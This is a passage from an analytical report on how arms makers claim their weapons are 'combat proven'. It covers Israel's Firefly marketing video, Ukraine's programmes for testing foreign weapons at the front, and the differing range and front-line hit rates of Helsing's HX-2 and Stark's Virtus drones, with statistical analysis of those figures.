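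Loewenstein replied that not every exporter needs a laboratory, and that the US had used Afghanistan and Iraq as one. Some governments buy Israeli technology in the hope of getting closer to Washington. Others bought spyware because earlier customers had used it against so many dissidents and journalists that it seemed to work. He also said that the laboratory was never only about sophisticated equipment, and that other states admire Israel's ability to get away with the occupation and the destruction of Gaza. This answers Machold's point about crude weapons, but it changes the thesis, because whether a state escapes punishment has no bearing on whether its drones hit the right target.

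Hever thinks the Gaza war has made Machold's account of a polished, surveillance-based security industry partly obsolete, because Israel turned to indiscriminate destruction. He also wants more attention to the people who live under these systems. Neither objection adds support for the sellers' claims of effectiveness.

Lee, in *Simulating the Contact Zone*, studied promotional videos and live demonstrations of crowd-control weapons. Explicit references to Israel's experience of terrorism were fairly rare, and companies preferred scenes of unrest that could be anywhere. One video for Skunk, a foul-smelling liquid that Israeli forces spray at protesters, included a clip from the West Bank, identifiable only by a barely visible Palestinian flag. For crowd-control weapons, at least, sellers often play down where they got their experience.

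Machold is right that neither a sale nor a critic's alarm is evidence of performance. His interviews show how companies build a reputation, but they don't measure performance either, so some of the products may be excellent.

### The Firefly video

Rafael was much more open about where it had used the Spike Firefly, a small loitering munition designed for fighting in cities, which an infantry soldier launches and controls in real time. Israel first used one in combat in the West Bank in July 2023. By February 2024, a Rafael executive had told Shephard Media that customers' interest had grown since the weapon's deployment (*Interest in Rafael’s Spike FireFly has increased after combat use in Gaza*, 2024). He cited no orders and named no customers, so this is only a seller's account of demand.

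In July 2025 Rafael posted a 14-second video in which a Firefly drone follows a person down a street, chases him as he runs for cover and explodes. Captions said the drone "identifies the target", tracks it and "neutralises the threat". Middle East Eye's *Israeli weapons firm Rafael uses Gaza killing in marketing campaign* reports that an open-source analyst traced the footage to al-Tawam in northern Gaza and dated it to between June and December 2024. The person did not appear to be armed, and it is unclear whether he was a fighter. Nimer Sultany, a legal scholar at SOAS in London, called the strike an apparent war crime.

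The accompanying posts marked two years of operational use with the slogan "Tested. Trusted. Tactical." and promised "pinpoint strikes with minimal collateral damage", even under satellite-navigation jamming and in bad weather. The video supports very little of this, because it shows one successful attack out of an unknown number, with no sign of jamming or bad weather. Rafael did not say how many Fireflies had failed to launch, missed or hurt bystanders. The captions also credit the drone with identifying its target, although a soldier controls it, so a buyer could not tell from them what the software did and what the soldier decided.

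Rafael did not answer Middle East Eye's questions before publication. The company later deleted the video without explaining why, according to StratPost's *Israel’s Rafael in controversy over video (again)*.

The defence news site TWZ describes an earlier US Army assessment of the Firefly in which seven infantry squads spent two days learning to operate it and used it in mock urban battles with inert rounds. Trials with ordinary soldiers are much closer to operational testing than an advertisement is, but the published account includes no hit rate or error rate.

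Combat use also changed the product. *Rafael updates Spike Firefly, redesignates as L-Spike 1x* (Wasserbly, 2025) reports that Rafael drew on two years of operations to extend the Firefly's range from 1.5 to 5 kilometres and alter its software, partly to improve daytime vision. As with Smart Shooter's rifle sight, the combat record therefore belongs to an earlier version.

The evidence for a second case is weaker. According to the Leiden review, Loewenstein's book describes an advertisement in which Elbit promoted a new drone with footage of air strikes in Gaza and the West Bank. Further investigation found that a strike in the footage had killed innocent Palestinians, including children. If so, Elbit presented the attack as a success, though anyone measuring safety would have counted it as a grave failure.

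No government appears to have refused the Firefly because of the video. The Irish Times (2025) reported the closest thing to an official response, a European Commission official's statement that the Commission was aware of the video and looking into it. Spain cut about $1 billion of Israeli arms contracts in 2025, by Loewenstein's estimate, and France barred Israel from an official presence at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2026. Both steps came amid opposition to Israel's conduct in Gaza rather than complaints that its companies lacked test data.

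Industry officials told the Associated Press that some countries that had vowed to shun Israeli weapons makers were quietly placing orders. The officials did not name the countries, and they had reason to make a boycott look weak. But European contracts, excluding Arrow 3, rose from at most $4.4 billion in 2024 to $6.9 billion in 2025.

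## Ukraine: a state programme for testing foreign systems at the front

Ukraine, whose competition worried Israel's export officials, offers foreign companies battlefield testing as a public service. Some companies had already taken their products to the war on their own, such as Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that offered the Ukrainian government its software in 2022. In July 2025 Brave1, a state platform that connects arms makers with army units and investors, opened a programme called Test in Ukraine. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*, quotes the programme's offer of "a clear roadmap" for foreign makers of drones, robots, electronic warfare equipment and AI products. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* also promotes the idea, telling American exporters that Ukraine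 provides "a unique opportunity to battle-test weapons".

### From application to the front

A company applies online, and Brave1 assesses whether the product is suitable. The two then agree on the form and conditions of the test, according to Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian firms. The company can take part in person or leave the work to Brave1. If it does not attend, it sends the product and gives some online training, and Ukrainian forces then try the product and report back, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*.

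Drones and other military goods need a permit from Ukraine's State Service for Export Control, while non-military goods can enter under ordinary customs rules, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*. Brave1 head Andrii Hrytseniuk said companies don't have to wait months for permission to test, according to UNITED24 Media.

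The product then goes to a proving ground with conditions close to combat. Brave1 introduces the company to soldiers, who recommend changes, and some companies also receive data and feedback from use at the front, according to Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026). A company can therefore benefit from the programme without its product being used in combat. The first participant, the German arms maker Diehl, tested a ground robot at a Ukrainian brigade's training ground. The official account, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, describes this as validation "in a live operational context", although there was no fighting at the training ground.

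DSEI Gateway's *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025) reported that 45 companies had applied by mid-August 2025. In May 2026 Hrytseniuk told Business Insider that hundreds had applied and dozens were testing, some of them on the battlefield. RBC-Ukraine's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні* reported in July that Airbus's defence division had signed a memorandum with Brave1 on testing in Ukraine. These figures cover applications and tests in progress, so they don't show how many products have finished testing, failed or reached the front.

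Ukraine gets an early look at foreign technology and a chance to arrange joint production. The company gets advice from experienced users and contacts with Ukrainian manufacturers, and it can cite the tests in its marketing.

### What a company needs before it can say "tested in Ukraine"

A company apparently needs very little to advertise its product as tested in Ukraine. The published procedure sets no minimum result and ends with a report to the company rather than a certificate. Hrytseniuk told Business Insider that the process lets companies say their products have been tested, and in some cases combat-proven, in Ukraine, but he did not give a threshold for either phrase. A company with a bad report could presumably keep it private and still advertise the test.

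Catarina Buchatskiy and Viktoriia Honcharuk of the Snake Island Institute, a defence analysis centre in Kyiv, want more Western companies to test in Ukraine. But in *Inside Ukraine’s Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026), they warn that "tested in Ukraine" may have become "a vague marketing label". Companies can use the phrase for systems that have served with front-line units through several rotations and been changed repeatedly until they could survive Russian jamming. Companies that "flew their drone once in a field outside Lviv" and took a photograph with a Ukrainian officer can use it too.

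Ukraine requires more before it accepts equipment for its own army. Under the general procedure in the Ministry of Defense's *Codification of military equipment samples*, the manufacturer writes a test programme, runs the tests and submits results for every characteristic it has declared. Military representatives check the technical documents, and a ministry commission compares the results with the declared figures. Drones and tactical electronic warfare equipment come under additional wartime rules, so the details may differ for them.

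Ukraine's rules require further tests, known as type tests, when the design of a mass-produced weapon changes. The manufacturer writes the test programme, appoints the test commission and may use its own site. Military representatives agree to the programme, choose the samples and take part in the tests. Under these rules the manufacturer has far more control than American law allows a contractor in operational testing of a major defence programme.

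A free state service called Iron Range comes closer to independent testing. Products go through trials on military ranges under an agreed method, and applicants receive official conclusions. According to Innovation Agency Lithuania, foreign companies can apply but face extra security and import checks.

In September 2026 the Ministry of Defense and Brave1 announced the results of a trial with a pass mark. *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням*, an article on the Ukrainian technology news site Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that seven companies entered drones with automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six companies passed and received recommendations for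 purchase.

All seven companies faced the same scenario, and the organisers published the pass mark. Most combat claims come with far less information. But three attempts are too few to establish reliability. If a drone hits with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 30% of the time would pass 22% of the time. The organisers did not say whether a failed launch used up an attempt. Their published scenario mentions neither jamming nor civilian vehicles, so a pass shows little about performance under electronic warfare and nothing about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

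The trial also came late. The ministry called it the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria. By then Ukrainian units were already striking targets with more than 70 types of systems based on AI and machine vision, and AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

The US Defense Department recently asked to run its own tests on a range of Ukrainian drones and electronic warfare systems that it might buy, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*.

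### Points for strikes on video

Ukraine also lets soldiers influence purchases through a reward scheme. Units earn points, called *yeBaly* or e-points, for strikes confirmed on video, and spend them on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market. Purchases with points have held at about 5 billion hryvnias a month since the spring of 2026, according to an interview with Hrytseniuk in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*.

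The scheme gives units a direct reason to care about reliability, because a drone that crashes on the way to its target earns them no points. Unlike a procurement office far from the front, they also have to use the equipment they choose. But as evidence for an outside buyer, the points leave out failures and injured bystanders, as Shield AI's count of targets does. The state could probably fill part of this gap by comparing the strikes with the number of drones each unit bought and used.

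### What the front can teach

The case for battlefield testing is stronger in Ukraine than almost anywhere else, because the country is defending itself against an invasion and its soldiers have to fight with whatever is available. The alternative to an unfinished drone may be an obsolete one or none at all, so long testing can also lead to deaths. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months. He could think of only one Western company ready to match that pace. Others take so long to refine a product that the battlefield may have changed by the time they finish.

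Soldiers can report a fault unusually quickly. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk describe a platoon commander who sends the manufacturer a 15-second video of a failed ground robot and, in ideal conditions, gets a software patch or new hardware within days. Some manufacturers send repair teams to the units. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian drone maker, says it makes up to 20 changes a month and can deliver a new version within a week, according to InternetUA's *Україна випробовує нову зброю за лічені дні, поки Захід витрачає роки* (2026). Helsing, a German maker of strike drones, also says it has improved its products after feedback from Ukrainian units.

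The lessons can lead to changes well beyond small repairs. Occam Industries, a British start-up, arrived with AI software that worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment carrying it was poorly suited to the front, a problem that a test of the software alone might not have exposed. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May 2026 Ukrainian-built drones were about to carry its software into combat.

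Front-line experience has probably made some systems safer for their operators too. Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine that many pilots used to sit beside their ground stations and antennas, where they could miss an incoming drone while concentrating on their own. About a year earlier, Brave1 had made remote control a priority so that pilots could work from a bunker elsewhere. He said remote control is now standard for interceptor drones and is spreading to bombers. He gave no casualty figures, but moving pilots away from an obvious target should reduce their risk.

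Feedback helps only if the company acts on it. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk report that firms focused on Western markets respond more slowly and are less likely to keep full-time staff in Ukraine. These firms have less incentive to improve their products for Ukrainian units, and some may avoid testing there because a failure would be visible. The companies with the most to gain abroad from the "combat proven" label may also learn the least from the front, which would make a Ukrainian test weaker evidence of quality.

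Frequent changes also make a combat record go out of date sooner. At 20 changes a month, a drone on sale in December could differ from the September version in about 60 ways, though many of those changes may be trivial and most are presumably improvements.

### Shield AI's V-BAT

The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, shows how battlefield testing can work well. Its development in Ukraine began before Test in Ukraine existed, when Russian jammers were making drones veer off course or crash. After eight months of changes, the V-BAT was tested near Kyiv for two days against seven jammers running at full power, according to DroneXL (2024). A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Kord said "a lot of the drones don't pass this test".

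In August 2024 Ukrainian special operators used the V-BAT near Dnipro after jamming had disabled their other reconnaissance drones. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, described the mission in GovExec's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024). The operators launched the drone from about 40 kilometres behind the front, flew it 100 kilometres beyond the front and found Russian Buk air defence missiles, which Ukrainian rocket fire then destroyed.

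The jamming test is better evidence than the mission. Ukrainians had a strong interest in getting a working drone, and other drones had failed. The mission shows that the V-BAT could succeed against a real enemy, but it is a single flight described by the seller. Neither account gives the number of flights attempted, the size of any navigation errors or the number of aircraft lost.

The test near Kyiv also casts some doubt on the claim that only a war can produce wartime conditions. It took place well away from the front, with jammers that the testers controlled. A test range can evidently imitate a good deal of front-line jamming if the people running it know what soldiers are facing. That knowledge came from the war, but companies can use it without risking a unit's safety each time.

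DroneXL reported that the Ukrainian government had requested hundreds of Shield AI systems by October 2024, which does not mean it bought them. The company announced 130 sorties in spring 2025, but these included operator training as well as real missions, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, so the number of combat flights was lower. Shield AI also donated four aircraft to a Ukrainian unit to connect the V-BAT to a Ukrainian strike drone, according to Janes. The V-BAT would send targeting data to the strike drone, a new task for which its reconnaissance record is only partial evidence.

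Shield AI has made much larger claims to other buyers. After the V-BAT took part in a US Army experiment, the company wrote that the aircraft had earned a "reputation for reliability", operating "with impunity" where satellite navigation and communications were unavailable. The text, which UAS Vision published as *Shield AI’s V-BAT Proves Resilience to EW at US Army Combat Test*, cites Ukraine as part of the proof. Passing a hard jamming test supports the claim that the V-BAT resists jamming, but showing that it operates "with impunity" would require a record of losses, which Shield AI did not supply.

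### Two million hours of drone footage

Since March 2026 Ukraine has also offered its partners video from its drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reports that a Cabinet resolution opened the data to Ukrainian companies and international partners, and that the collection includes millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights. According to DW, more than two million hours of footage are available through the online portal, with over five terabytes added every day.

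*9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that only eligible allies and companies can access the data, which they can use to train models for semi-autonomous weapons. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov presents the arrangement as an exchange in which partners get real combat data and Ukraine gets faster systems (Euromaidan Press, *AI data for autonomous drone development*, 2026). Steckler and Winter-Levy see the offer as a way for Kyiv to turn its data into strategic leverage (*Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026).

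This footage could improve AI in ways that staged video can't, because opposing forces are really trying to hide their vehicles and jam the drones filming them. But before the video can be used to train a model to recognise vehicles, a person or another program usually has to mark each vehicle in a frame and label it, for example as a "tank" or "truck".

Ukraine does not appear to have published an error rate for its labels or named an outside body that checks them. If the annotators often mark burnt-out vans as military trucks, a model trained on those frames will learn the same mistake. If its developers then test it on other frames from the same collection, the model will score better for repeating the mistake, and nobody will notice the problem until the model misidentifies a van somewhere else.

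There also appears to be no published test of whether models trained on this footage work in other countries. Conditions vary even within Ukraine. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk note that hills affect radio signals on some parts of the front and that drones guided by fibre-optic cable appeared in some places before others. Conditions in another country could differ far more from those in the training footage. An ally could check by testing the models on footage of its own terrain and traffic that the developer has not seen.

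### Who bears the risk

Soldiers bear much of the risk when systems are tested at the front. If a reconnaissance drone loses its link, a unit may miss an approaching attack, and if a ground robot breaks down, someone may have to fetch it under fire. Company employees are also at risk. Ark Robotics, whose staff regularly travel to the front to test its products, calls the work very dangerous. Fortune reported that Shield AI moved its employees to a new site because the V-BAT was attracting Russian attention.

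Soldiers may know that a system is new, but civilians who still live near the front have no such warning and no say in the trial, even though the programme's priorities include missiles and ammunition as well as drones. The OECD incident database entry *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025) describes significant risks but records no harm. That is weak reassurance, because a computer generated the entry from news of the launch, before the programme had much of a record.

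If a trial under the programme damages a drone, its maker can donate it to Ukraine or ship it home, The Kyiv Independent reports. Public descriptions of the rules also cover imports and data protection, but they do not explain who would compensate a soldier or civilian injured by a faulty product. Private contracts may settle this, though an injured civilian would not be a party to them.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defense maintains that a person always makes the decision to use a weapon. That suggests responsibility lies with the Ukrainian operator and the state, which is responsible under international law for the conduct of its forces. It doesn't settle who is to blame if the guidance software fails after the pilot has let go of the controls, as pilots did in the September trial. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk point out that when a frontline unit modifies a jointly developed product's software or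 hardware, most existing contracts leave it unclear who owns the next version. If ownership is unclear, it will also be hard to establish who should pay for the harm the product causes.

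## Helsing and Stark: AI strike drones that scored differently on the range and in combat

In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved the purchase of thousands of loitering munitions from two young companies, Helsing of Munich and Stark of Berlin. Both had sent drones to Ukraine and mentioned it in their publicity. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, had also tested their drones on its own ranges. Unlike most "combat proven" products, Helsing's HX-2 has published scores from both a test range and a war. The scores were very different, and several became public only through leaks.

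### What the companies said about Ukraine

The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, takes off from a catapult and can fly up to 100 kilometres. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* describes three jobs that Helsing's software is supposed to do on board. It matches images from a downward-facing camera against stored maps, so the drone can navigate without satellite signals. It tracks the target by itself in the final approach, even if the radio link fails. It can also recognise and classify possible targets, though a person has to approve the strike.

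When Helsing unveiled the HX-2 in December 2024, it said that "the core technology is currently deployed in Ukraine". The drone Ukraine had at the time was the HF-1, a simpler model that Helsing supplied jointly with a Ukrainian manufacturer. Two months later, Helsing (2025) announced that it would build 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine, in addition to an earlier order for 4,000 drones, and said that AI made the HX-2 resistant to electronic warfare.

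According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, the HX-2 was still going through qualification in Ukraine in July 2025. A Euromaidan Press headline that month said Ukraine was already destroying Russian equipment with the HX-2, but the combat figures in the article, several hundred drones used out of 1,950 delivered, are for the older HF-1.

Stark's claim has a similar weakness. The company says it delivers its Virtus drone to the front in Ukraine. But a spokesperson said in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* that the system used there differs from the German and British versions, because a reconnaissance drone finds the target and a separate munition strikes it. So even an excellent record in Ukraine would be only partial evidence about the drone Germany was buying. Stark has also written that its systems worked reliably in battlefield conditions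 during a Bundeswehr exercise, but an exercise doesn't test them against a real enemy.

### The scores, in order

Germany signed two contracts in April 2025 so that its troops could try out loitering munitions early (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr procures loitering munition, and together with Latvia and Norway, anti-tank mines*). By July the Bundeswehr had rearranged its trials schedule to get results by the end of the year, according to Janes.

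The first results leaked in the autumn. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, describe press reports that the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches and the Virtus missed in both attempts during a secret comparison at the Munster training area in October. The Virtus had also missed in both attempts at a British Army exercise in Kenya, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Financial Times investigation. In Kenya, one drone caught fire on impact after a battery fault. In Germany, another veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland, so these failures raised a question of safety as well as reliability.

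The accounts conflict on where Helsing scored its 17 hits. The Jerusalem Post's summary places them in Kenya and credits the HX-2 with five hits in the German session. The total may well be right, but readers can't tell which of two countries' terrain, weather and targets it reflects.

Stark did not deny the failures. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times," it wrote, adding that this was how it developed a product. It also told Militarnyi that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. Both accounts could be true if Stark counted every flight and the observers counted only attempted strikes. Two people told the Financial Times that Stark had refused to let soldiers fly the drones. If so, the trial lacked the ordinary users that operational test and evaluation requires.

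In December General Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, said both drones had a hit probability above 90% and that this was good enough to begin buying them. Kohanets and Frolova's account of his remarks does not include the number of shots or a separate figure for each drone. The Bundeswehr also released video of drones attacking a truck-sized target at another range, in the Altmark region.

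On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a leaked internal presentation from the German Defence Ministry, dated 20 November 2025. According to Kyiv Post's full summary, only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Both Helsing models were supposed to use AI for guidance in mid-flight and on final approach, and for finding targets by camera, but they lacked the components for all three. Kutielieva and Balachuk's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* summarises the same Bloomberg story more mildly, saying that some AI components were missing. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical trouble with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

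Later that month the newspaper Welt and POLITICO reported a second set of figures, in which the HX-2 had reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments. Militarnyi traces these figures to a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of the POLITICO article, attributes most of the failures to technical problems rather than Russian countermeasures. The video link was unstable, the drone had trouble acquiring targets and its sensors were too rigid.

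### Helsing's replies

Helsing (2026) responded to Bloomberg's story the day it appeared. The company wrote that front-line testing had succeeded and that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for use at the front and listed it in a central ordering system. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone, and that the unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 more. Helsing also said it was delivering several hundred a month, and that the HX-2 had consistently scored at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

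The company also told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation, and it rejected the claim of frequent launch failures. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, a company spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". A spokeswoman for the German ministry partly confirmed this, saying that its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. The 25% figure may still be right, but outsiders cannot see how the presentation's compilers arrived at it.

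Helsing told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few to draw reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates are not unusual in combat. It had also called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging".

The requests for more drones are evidence that some soldiers thought the HX-2 was worth having. But they are not orders, although The Defense Post calls them that. Germany pays for the drones, so a unit risks little by asking for more. If a few dozen flights were too few to show that the drone was unreliable, they were also too few to support Helsing's claim that the same front-line testing was a success.

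### How much 14 flights can show

An exact 95% confidence interval addresses Helsing's statistical point. The interval contains every true hit rate that fits the observed score reasonably well. For 17 hits in 17 attempts, the lowest such rate *p* solves *p*¹⁷ = 0.025, which gives about 80%. A drone with that hit rate would score 17 out of 17 about once in 40 sets of 17 attempts.

For 5 hits in 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 65%. If the true hit rate were 13%, a drone would score five or more hits in only one in 40 such trials, and if it were 65%, five or fewer hits would be equally rare. If testers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval this way each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

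| Trial | Hits | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2, reportedly at Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| HX-2, Ukrainian front, reported January 2026 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13% to 65% |
| HX-2, US Army exercise in Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64% to 99% |
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany, October 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60% |

So Helsing was right that the combat figure is very imprecise. It fits both a poor drone that hits one time in eight and a decent one that hits nearly two times in three, but not one that hits almost every time.

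Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between the results at Munster and at the front. The two intervals do not overlap. If the 22 hits and 9 misses from all 31 flights were randomly reassigned between the two trials, all nine misses would land in the Ukrainian group about once in 10,000 tries.

That calculation assumes that each flight is independent and that nobody selected the results, but either assumption could be wrong. One faulty catapult can spoil several launches in a row, and a leaker has as much reason as a company to select two weeks of results that support their case. But the selection would have to be severe to produce a gap this large.

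The Virtus figures are harder to interpret. No hits in four attempts would not be very surprising for a drone that hits half the time, since the chance is 1 in 16, but for a drone that hits 90% of the time the chance is 1 in 10,000. Either Stark improved the Virtus considerably between October and December, or the December trials were easier, or both. Breuer's figure isn't enough to settle this without the number of shots. Ten hits in ten, for example, would still be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 69%, and it would take 36 straight hits to rule out anything below 90%.

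### Failed launches, near misses and other things to count

A hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a crew carries 20 drones to a launch site, 5 take off and 4 hit their targets. The maker can correctly advertise a hit rate of 80% per launch, but only 20% of the drones the crew had to carry and assemble hit a target. A buyer deciding how many drones to stock needs the 20% figure.

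One crew's hit rate with the HX-2 varies widely depending on what is counted. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter followed soldiers testing the drone near Pokrovsk in March. On the first attempt, the motor did not start. On the second, the drone took off, but clouds had moved in, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew gave up the mission. On their next deployment, after the reporter had left, they hit a truck. If that last drone launched on the first try, the crew scored one hit in three launch attempts (33%), one in two missions (50%), or one in one completed attack (100%).

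Hit rates also depend on whether near misses count as hits. IMI, a German institute that campaigns against militarisation, quotes Welt's report on a Ukrainian unit that counted "hits or near misses" in about 40% of its missions. Nearly one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or a defect. The results of the American exercise in Lithuania listed 15 hits and 2 near misses separately, which would be 17 out of 17 under the Ukrainian unit's rule. Near misses also matter for safety, because a warhead that misses its target still explodes elsewhere.

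Multiplying the leaked figures for drones that launched (25%) and drones that reached their targets (36%) would show that only 9% of HX-2s worked only if both figures came from the same trial and the 36% covered only drones that had launched. The published accounts describe 14 "deployments" or "cases", so the nine failures among them may already include failed launches, which multiplying would count twice. The two figures may also come from different dates, crews and batches of drones. The 9% would be no more reliable than the 25% produced by multiplying the front-line launch rate by the perfect score at Munster.

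### What could explain the gap

Conditions on the test range and at the front differed in almost every respect, so the published figures cannot show how much each difference affected the drones' results. They do make some explanations more plausible than others.

Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the link between the HX-2 and its operators. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* also blames Russian jamming for the 5-of-14 result, whereas POLITICO emphasises technical faults. These may partly be the same problem, since jamming would quickly expose a weak video link. Mikhail Samus, a military analyst, suggests in The Insider's *Germany plans to buy €536 worth of kamikaze drones* that conditions at the front had changed by the time the drone went into production.

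Officials and company representatives told reporters that the combat data came from an earlier configuration of the drone, according to Defence24. If the AI components really were missing, the crews in Ukraine had to steer by radio all the way to the target, which the HX-2's software is meant to make unnecessary. The drones at Munster may have had those components, in which case the two scores belong to different products with the same name. Helsing declined to tell POLITICO how the versions for different armies differ, citing confidentiality.

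Crews at the front have to find and identify their targets, whereas on a range they usually know where the target is and that it is legitimate. Defence24 reports that the HX-2's camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators flew dangerously close to identify what they were looking at and lost drones doing so. A trial against a truck or tank in an open field would be unlikely to reveal that fault.

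The Pokrovsk crew considered wind, rain and cloud carefully when choosing a day to fly, but still had to abandon the flight. The soldiers attributed their later hit to better weather.

Crew inexperience may explain some of the misses, but having experts present didn't solve the problem. Welt, as quoted by IMI, reported that Helsing employees went to the front with a Ukrainian unit after the unit's failures, and that several drones still crashed straight after launch.

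The HX-2 scored better on the range than in its first combat use, but its combat results could improve. Senior sergeant Oleksandr Karpyuk told DW that the HF-1 also did badly at first, but that its maker acted on soldiers' complaints and the drone has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He would keep using the HX-2 as well. The crew's commander liked its speed and agility but called it vulnerable to electronic warfare, as most drones are. His crew had found other faults that they did not want to make public.

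Soldiers of another unit, the 59th Brigade, reported that about 80% of launched HX-2s hit their targets, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, a summary of a video by the state outlet UNITED24 Media. They blamed the rest on faulty catapult launches and lost signals, so the figure appears to count at least some failed launches as misses. The rate is much better than 5 of 14, which would be consistent with the drone having improved. But the summary doesn't give the number of flights, and soldiers on state media have little reason to criticise equipment that an ally is paying for.

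None of these scores measures safety for civilians. The best evidence on that comes from Simon Brünjes, Helsing's head of sales, who said in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens. By the following spring, the Pokrovsk crew was using software that could pick out targets by itself, though the pilot confirmed each one before the drone attacked on its own. The commander said the software still could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed.

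### What Ukraine and Germany ordered

Before the problems appeared, Ukraine had agreed in 2024 to take 4,000 HF-1s. About half had arrived, and according to the leaked presentation, about 40% of those were in storage. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine and Helsing were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2, a switch Helsing says they had planned from the start. Bloomberg's sources said that the setbacks had reduced demand and that Germany would not pay for another order until Ukraine expressed interest. Later reports of Ukrainian interest do not identify a new contract.

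Germany went ahead with the contracts. The ministry had planned for them to include options that could bring the totals to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). Stark's possible total was nearly twice Helsing's, although its drone had missed all four targets in the October trials. Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was considering the Ukrainian data on the HX-2.

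On 25 February the budget committee approved about €269 million for each company. It also capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote before the ministry could spend more, as Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports. The caps cut the possible total by more than half, but the committee approved the money without waiting for better combat results.

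The contracts give the Bundeswehr ways to respond to poor performance. Defence24 reports that they include strict performance targets, and a Bundeswehr statement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) mentions defined criteria for termination and clauses that allow for new technology. According to Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, deliveries also depend on acceptance trials. The public accounts do not give the pass marks, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the terms are. However, the planned Helsing contract provided for 15% of the money to be paid in advance.

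hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25% in combat for the loitering munitions it is buying. The ministry planned to buy 4,350 HX-2s. If it used them all, a 25% rate would mean about 1,090 hits, and a 90% rate about 3,900. A planner who assumed the lower rate was not relying on the range scores, and 25% is well within the interval for the Ukrainian data. That makes it hard to argue that impressive trials simply misled Germany. It may have decided that its new brigade in Lithuania needed a mediocre drone soon more than a better one later.

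The timetable supports that reading. According to CPM Defence Network, development, testing, qualification and preparation for service partly overlap so that troops get the drones sooner. The Bundeswehr says it still requires full proof of safety, function and effect. Future users have taken part in the trials from early on, which should help expose faults like the missing zoom. In April, Germany also added a third supplier by ordering Rheinmetall's FV-014, which is due for delivery in early 2027 after qualification, according to SPARTANAT's *Loitering Munition FV-014 is landing* (2026).

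### The newest results

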